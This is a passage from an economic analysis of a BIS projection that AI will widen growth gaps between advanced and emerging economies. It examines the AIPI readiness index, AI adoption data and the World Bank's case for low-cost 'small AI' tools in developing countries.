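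The February bulletin reports early job losses in call centres in the two countries. In July, Aldasoro and colleagues described job displacement as limited so far, with early signs in call centres and business centres. They don't name the countries, say how many jobs were affected, or compare them with similar work that AI can't yet do. Call centres also lose staff when clients cut costs or move contracts to a cheaper country, so a fall in employment would not by itself show that AI was the cause. China Daily's *Asia-Pacific urged to ready workers for AI* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the IMF warned of skills gaps and job problems from the technology boom across the Asia-Pacific region, a much broader concern than job losses in call centres.

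A convincing study would track employment at the same outsourcing companies from before 2023 and compare simple customer support with work that is harder to automate. It would also need revenue data, because a fall in employment can mean opposite things for GDP. Suppose 100 agents in Manila answer calls for an American retailer. With an AI assistant as good as the one in the customer support experiment, their company would need 87 agents to answer the same calls. If it kept the contract at the old price, output per worker in the Philippines would rise, much as the projection assumes.

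If the retailer instead replaced the agents with its own AI system, the productivity gain would appear in American GDP and the Philippines would lose an export. A simulation without trade can't produce this outcome. If a hypothetical country where outsourcing exports make up 5% of GDP lost a fifth of them, and the displaced workers produced half as much in other jobs, its GDP would fall by 0.5%, a quarter of the projected gap. India is less likely to lose that share of its GDP because its economy is large and varied.

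### Separating demand from productivity

The projection is about total factor productivity, but data centre construction, chip exports and rising share prices mostly reflect demand for AI. They can raise GDP, and even output per worker, in a country where hardly anyone uses AI. A chip factory produces far more per worker than a restaurant, so Korea's average productivity rises when chips become a larger part of its economy. It also rises when factories run closer to full capacity.

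The IMF makes this distinction explicit in its forecasts. In its July baseline, it assumed that the technology cycle would slow from its current pace and that AI would bring no extra boost to productivity. Korea's upgrade in July was therefore a forecast of more exports and investment, and is not evidence of whether Korean firms use AI well. IANS reports that in October the IMF still saw a gap between large gains on specific tasks and modest effects in economy-wide data.

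A crash in AI investment would not refute the projection either. It would cut growth in Taiwan and Korea and lower the price of chips and servers, which would help countries that import them. The crash would be evidence against a productivity gain of 0.5% a year if it happened because firms had found AI less useful than they expected, but not if it was caused by expensive borrowing.

Support for the projection would have to come from industries that use AI but don't make it, such as finance, education and professional services. TFP in these industries should rise relative to its pre-2023 trend, and rise more in countries that are readier for AI. The sample would need to range from poorly prepared economies like Nepal to well-prepared ones like Singapore, and exclude industries that make chips and computers. People in South Africa use more AI than the country's readiness would suggest. If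 TFP in South African banking rose as much as in Danish banking, readiness would be a poor guide to the growth gap. Equal gains in every country would remove most of the projected gap without casting doubt on AI's overall effect.

Total GDP is a much weaker test, even over the full decade. If, for example, each country's annual growth varied randomly with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, independently of other countries, a comparison of 23 advanced economies with 47 emerging and developing ones would have a margin of error of about 3.2 points after ten years. A true gap of 2 points could easily be measured as zero or 4. Shocks that hit many countries together, such as the 2026 rise in oil prices, would widen that margin.

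## Judging what it would take to close the readiness gap

The BIS bulletin advises emerging economies to invest in infrastructure, skills and institutions. In its more optimistic scenario, every country halves its readiness gap with the United States. The median emerging economy would have to raise its AIPI score from 0.54 to about 0.65, slightly above China's and Malaysia's. The typical emerging economy probably could not do this in a decade, though some could. The World Bank gives much the same advice but is more hopeful, because it thinks cheap AI tools can work in places with poor infrastructure and few specialists.

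### How far countries would have to go

The United States scores 0.77. The table shows the halfway point for several starting scores and which economies were near that level in 2023.

| Starting point | AIPI score | Halfway to the US score | Economies near that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal | 0.35 | 0.56 | Croatia and Greece (0.58) |
| India | 0.49 | 0.63 | China and Malaysia (0.63) |
| Median emerging economy | 0.54 | 0.655 | Between Malaysia and the EU average (0.68) |
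| China | 0.63 | 0.70 | Median advanced economy (0.71) |

Malaysia's score is also the target the IMF sets for emerging Asia in its scenario with better preparedness.

The median emerging economy needs to add 0.115 to its index score, which would be very hard to do through a single part of the index. Each part can contribute at most 0.25. At the emerging-economy median, digital infrastructure, skills and regulation each contribute 0.14, so a perfect score on one of them would add only 0.11. Innovation and economic integration contributes 0.12, so a nearly perfect score there would be enough. Matching the median advanced economy on both infrastructure and regulation would add 0.10, which is still too little. A country that improved evenly across all four parts would have to close about two-thirds of its gap with the median advanced economy on each.

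The level of readiness needed to close the gap also rises as other countries improve, because the index measures a country's position relative to others. If broadband use doubled everywhere, every score would stay the same.

### How fast the indicators have moved

The AIPI is a snapshot for 2023, so it gives no direct evidence of how fast countries improve. Gambacorta and colleagues defend the age of the data by arguing that structural conditions change slowly. If so, the scenario in which the gaps halve is less plausible.

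Figures on company websites, cited in the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), support them. Fewer than 50% of firms in developing economies have a website, up from 26% in the late 2000s, while the share in advanced economies rose from 55% to more than 82%. Developing economies are still below the level advanced economies had reached in the late 2000s, and the gap in percentage points has grown slightly. They did catch up somewhat in relative terms, from 47% of the advanced-economy rate to about 60%, but a score on a 0-to-1 scale depends on the gap in points.

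Low-income countries have much further to go on the basics. Fewer than half of their people had electricity in 2023, and about a quarter used the internet in 2024, compared with 93% in high-income countries. A small fixed broadband plan in low-income countries costs 29% of the average monthly income.

Some indicators can improve faster. India opened its telecoms industry to full foreign ownership, and the World Bank credits the resulting competition with a rapid rise in internet use. Of the 3.4 billion people worldwide without mobile internet, about 3.1 billion already live within range of a signal, and high cost is one reason they stay offline. Cutting taxes on cheap smartphones could connect some of them long before new towers reach people without a signal. Only 38% of governments in developing economies have an online services portal. Building one is also quicker than building a school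 system, since a child who starts school in 2027 won't finish until nearly 2040.

The simulated lead of advanced economies falls below 1 point only if the readiness gaps halve at or near the start of the ten years of AI productivity gains. If halving them took 20 years of steady progress, the gaps would average 87.5% of their original size during those ten years, and a 2-point lead would shrink to about 1.75 points.

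### What earlier technologies suggest

Poorer countries have had to wait less and less for new technologies. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn traced the spread of inventions since the late 1700s and found that most reached rich countries first and poorer ones later. According to Gambacorta and colleagues' summary of the work, countries adopted a technology faster if they had more human capital and already used its predecessors. The World Bank puts the delay for lower-income countries at about 80 years for the steam engine, 40 for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet. ChatGPT took months, and middle-income countries accounted for half of its traffic within six months of its release.

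A technology can arrive in a country without many people using it. Electricity, for instance, has arrived once the capital has a power station, but it does little for output until factories run on it. Comin and Mestieri measured arrival and intensity of use separately. They found that poorer countries' delays in getting new technologies shrank, while the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively they used them grew.

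AI seems to be following the same pattern. Middle-income countries account for half of ChatGPT's traffic, which is less than their share of the world's population. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income ones and 0.7% in low-income ones. (The figures count devices rather than people and miss much of China's use, so the upper-middle figure is too low.) Internet users in high-income countries were about 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as those in low-income countries, although exposure to AI was only about three times as high.

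The World Bank's 2026 survey of formal firms with at least five workers shows a wider gap for more demanding uses. The developing-country figures are averages for India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand.

| Use of AI | United States | Six developing countries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, all firms | 34% | 20% | 59% |
| Agents or automated processes, all firms | 24% | 10% | 42% |
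| Agents or automated processes, firms with 20 or more workers | 42% | 14% | 33% |

Agents can do far more of a firm's work than chatbots can, so the lower ratios are more worrying for a productivity projection. They are well below the emerging economies' median readiness, which is about 70% of the American level.

### Which part of readiness to improve first

The BIS regressions don't help a government choose which of the four parts of the AIPI to improve. The estimated effects of the four parts are nearly the same, and the regressions don't include the cost of improving each one. Training a million teachers and passing a data protection law could raise the index by the same amount at very different costs.

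The index also adds up its parts, so a high score on one can offset a low score on another. A country with 0.15 on each of the four parts has the same total as one with 0.20 on three parts and zero on the fourth. Gambacorta and colleagues infer that the combination of parts matters because the whole index gives a stronger result. Their regression doesn't test this, since it has no terms that multiply one part by another.

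The World Bank argues that spending in one area achieves much less when others are neglected. One of its examples is a Google Health tool that screens photographs of patients' eyes for damage from diabetes. In clinics, the tool rejected more than a fifth of the images because the lighting was poor. Slow connections also meant that uploads took more than a minute instead of seconds, and one clinic lost its internet for two hours in a single day. Better lamps would have been a good investment in these clinics, but no index of national readiness would have shown that need.

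If the parts of AI readiness depend on one another, it is best to start with whatever holds a country back most. In much of sub-Saharan Africa that is electricity. About a third of rural schools there lack regular power, and two-thirds lack a consistent internet connection. Electricity is not among the AIPI's indicators, although it affects several of them.

In countries that already have power and internet, providing information may be the cheapest way to start. Firms in the six developing countries most often cited lack of knowledge and high cost as reasons for not using AI. In Czechia, a programme of training and peer learning raised AI adoption within firms by 26%. In a study of accelerator start-ups in middle- and high-income countries, telling founders how other firms had used AI successfully raised adoption by 44% and almost doubled revenue. Founders who join an accelerator are unusually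 keen to grow, so an ordinary shop would probably gain less. Still, these programmes take months rather than the years that schools and power grids require.

Management may also matter. In the six-country survey, firms with above-median management practices were 17% more likely to use AI, but well-run firms differ in other ways, so better management may not be the cause. The AIPI doesn't measure management directly, so a country could raise its score considerably while its firms remained badly run.

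### Why spending on skills can leak abroad

In the February bulletin's annex, Gambacorta and colleagues compare 22 economies by how often LinkedIn members report AI skills. India ranks first, ahead of the United States, but it ranks last for net migration of AI-skilled members relative to LinkedIn membership. More of these members left India than arrived in 2023. Turkey and Korea ranked just above India, while Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates gained the most.

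When an engineer trained in India moves to California, India has paid for the education but the United States gets much of the productivity. The AIPI can miss this loss because education spending and science graduates raise India's score. Such emigration could even widen the growth gap while the measured readiness gap narrows.

India's net loss of AI specialists in 2023 was small, at most about one person per 10,000 LinkedIn members. But there are few AI specialists to begin with. If, hypothetically, 100 in every 10,000 members had AI skills, losing one a year would remove a tenth of them in a decade, and those who leave may well be among the best. Remittances, returning workers and contracts with firms at home offset some of the loss, which the LinkedIn figures don't capture.

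People with advanced AI skills are the most likely to emigrate, because AI companies recruit specialists worldwide and cluster where other specialists already work. People with basic skills mostly stay. More than 1.3 million Indian officials have completed AI courses on a government training platform, for example, but learning to use a chatbot is unlikely to get them jobs abroad. A government that wants wider use of AI can therefore spend on literacy and digital skills without losing much of the benefit to emigration. To build its own AI industry, it also has to give specialists a reason to stay, such as research jobs and funding for start-ups.

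### The World Bank's case for small AI

The World Bank published its report on 4 August 2026. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said in the Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) that AI "has thrown developing economies a lifeline, and they should seize it", and argued that they don't need large models or big data centres to do so.

The World Bank thinks AI could do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, because it could help make up for a shortage of expertise. Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 doctors per 10,000 people in 2019, against a world average of 16.7, and training enough doctors, teachers and farm advisers could take generations. If AI lets a nurse read a scan or a shopkeeper get decent business advice, it adds a service that was missing, whereas in a rich country it may only make an existing one cheaper.

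Developing countries also have a smaller share of jobs at risk. Generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones, and make workers more productive in another 16.2%, compared with 18.7%. But the risk is lower partly because AI is less useful for the work people in developing countries do now. Counting both categories, it could affect 20.7% of jobs there, compared with 32.9% in high-income countries.

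The World Bank recommends that countries first adopt existing tools, such as chatbots, then adapt AI to local languages, laws and conditions, and then advance to building frontier models. It expects most of the benefits to come from adapting. In Nigeria, for example, a medical tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. Few countries can afford to build frontier models. The five largest American data centre operators planned to spend about $775 billion in 2026, more than Argentina's yearly GDP.

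"Small AI" is the World Bank's name for AI tools that work where power, internet access and devices are scarce. Some run a small model on a phone without a connection. One of these, Nuru, identifies crop diseases from photographs of leaves. Others use a large model in a data centre, which people reach through ordinary calls or text messages.

Rori, a mathematics tutor that pupils in Ghana use by text message on basic phones, is an example of the second kind. In a randomised trial, pupils had two 30-minute sessions a week for eight months, and their scores improved by roughly as much as in a normal year of school. It cost about $5 per pupil to run. That is a large gain for the money, but it covers one subject and depends on a large model that someone else built. The pupils also won't start work for years, so little of the benefit would reach GDP within the BIS's ten-year horizon.

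A trial in Kenya was less encouraging. It gave small business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp that could help with stock, customers and marketing. Businesses that were already doing well improved, but weaker ones did worse. Their owners were more likely to follow generic advice that didn't suit their business, while stronger owners kept asking until they got something useful. Both groups had the same access, so cheaper models alone won't solve this problem.

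Good evidence of this kind is scarce. A background review for the report found 9,762 studies of AI in digital health, but only 17 measured its causal effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care in low-resource settings. Successful pilots are also more likely to attract attention than failed ones. The trials are a good reason to test many cheap tools, but they don't yet support a forecast of faster national growth.

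### Whether cheap models lower the readiness needed

The price of processing a million tokens (pieces of text) with a model about as good as the original ChatGPT fell from about $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 two years later. Over roughly the same period, the smallest model at that level shrank from 540 billion parameters (the internal values that store what it has learned) to 3.8 billion, small enough for a laptop or phone. Developers can also download open models and adapt them without paying for each use. PROMPTS, a service that answers questions from new and expectant mothers in Kenya, uses a Swahili version of Meta's open Llama model and has enrolled more than 3 million users.

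The price of AI matters more where wages are low. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and saves a worker an hour and a half a week. At a wage of $30 an hour, the time saved is worth about $195 a month. At $2 an hour, it is worth $13, so the firm would lose money. If an open model cut the cost to $2 a month, firms at both wages would gain. The AIPI includes the cost of internet access but not the cost of AI relative to wages, so it misses one way poorer countries can become readier without reform.

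The survey of firms offers some evidence that simple uses of AI do not require high readiness. Kenyan and Nigerian firms report using AI at rates similar to American firms, and at higher rates than firms in Mexico and Thailand, which are much richer countries. Even among Nigerian firms that keep their records mainly by hand, 21% use AI in some form, mostly chatbots on mobile phones.

Even a cheap AI model is useful only to someone who has a charged phone and can use its answers. In low-income countries, 37% of adults don't own a mobile phone. In sub-Saharan Africa, 89% of ten-year-olds can't read and understand a simple text, so a tutor that works by text message would be of little use to most of them. Voice services such as Ask Viamo Anything, which answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call, don't require reading. But tools designed around missing infrastructure can do less. A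 phone call is enough for a farmer to ask about a pest but not for a bank to run its accounts.

Adapting cheap models also brings back some of the costs they avoid, because someone has to collect local data, test the tool and maintain it. People with the skills to do this are scarce and sometimes emigrate. New open models may also become less common. About 40% of notable models released in 2025 were open, down from 56% in 2020. Existing open models will stay available but fall behind the best ones.

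Cheap tools probably lower the readiness needed for advice, tutoring and simple office work, but lower it much less for the complex uses that would raise productivity most in finance or manufacturing. To match the half-gap scenario on their own, they would have to help the median emerging economy as much as a 0.115 rise in its AIPI score would.

### Where the BIS and the World Bank disagree

Although their headlines differ, the BIS and the World Bank both expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poorer economies if present conditions continue, and both want better infrastructure, skills and institutions. The BIS stresses the size of the gap, while the World Bank focuses more on what governments can do about it.

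The World Bank's growth estimates are worse for emerging economies than the BIS's. At current rates of AI use and with today's jobs, the World Bank expects the productivity benefits to be more than twice as large in advanced economies. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises average potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in emerging and developing ones. AI therefore adds 1.6 percentage points more to annual growth in advanced economies than in the others, eight times the BIS figure of about 0.2.

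Much of that difference comes from a larger assumed productivity gain. But emerging economies also get a smaller fraction of the rich countries' boost, a third in the World Bank scenario compared with about 70% under the readiness formula used earlier to approximate the BIS result. The World Bank starts from AI use, which is more unequal than readiness, and attributes about two-thirds of the gap in benefits to differences in use. If the rich countries' benefit were 2 and the emerging countries' were 1, equal use would raise the emerging countries' benefit to about 1.67.

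The World Bank doesn't expect AI use to become equal across countries soon. In its baseline, the share of people using AI in low- and middle-income countries rises more than tenfold by 2035, but the gap with high-income countries widens from 24 to 46 percentage points. In its more hopeful scenario, the gap doesn't close until 2055. The Bank considers a narrower gap by 2035 unlikely, but it is optimistic that developing countries can gain a lot from AI without catching up quickly.

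The BIS and the World Bank disagree about how fixed readiness is. The BIS simulation gives each country one level of readiness that applies to all industries and uses of AI. The World Bank says the level needed depends on the tool, and that developers can design a tool for the conditions a country already has. The trials support the World Bank's view, at least for narrow tasks.

The BIS and the World Bank also differ on where AI will be useful. Farming ranks last in the BIS's exposure scores because most of the work is physical. The World Bank regards it as one of the most promising areas because a farmer's decisions can matter as much as the labour. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts led some farmers to spend up to a third more on their farms, while others saved as much as $560 each by changing their plans. AI helped these farmers plan rather than doing the physical work,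 so a measure of how far it can perform a farmer's tasks would miss most of this benefit.

If better forecasts and advice raised farm output by, for illustration, 5% in a country where farming makes up 15% of GDP, total output would rise by about 0.75%, equal to more than a third of the projected 2-point gap. Nobody has yet shown a gain of that size across a whole country.
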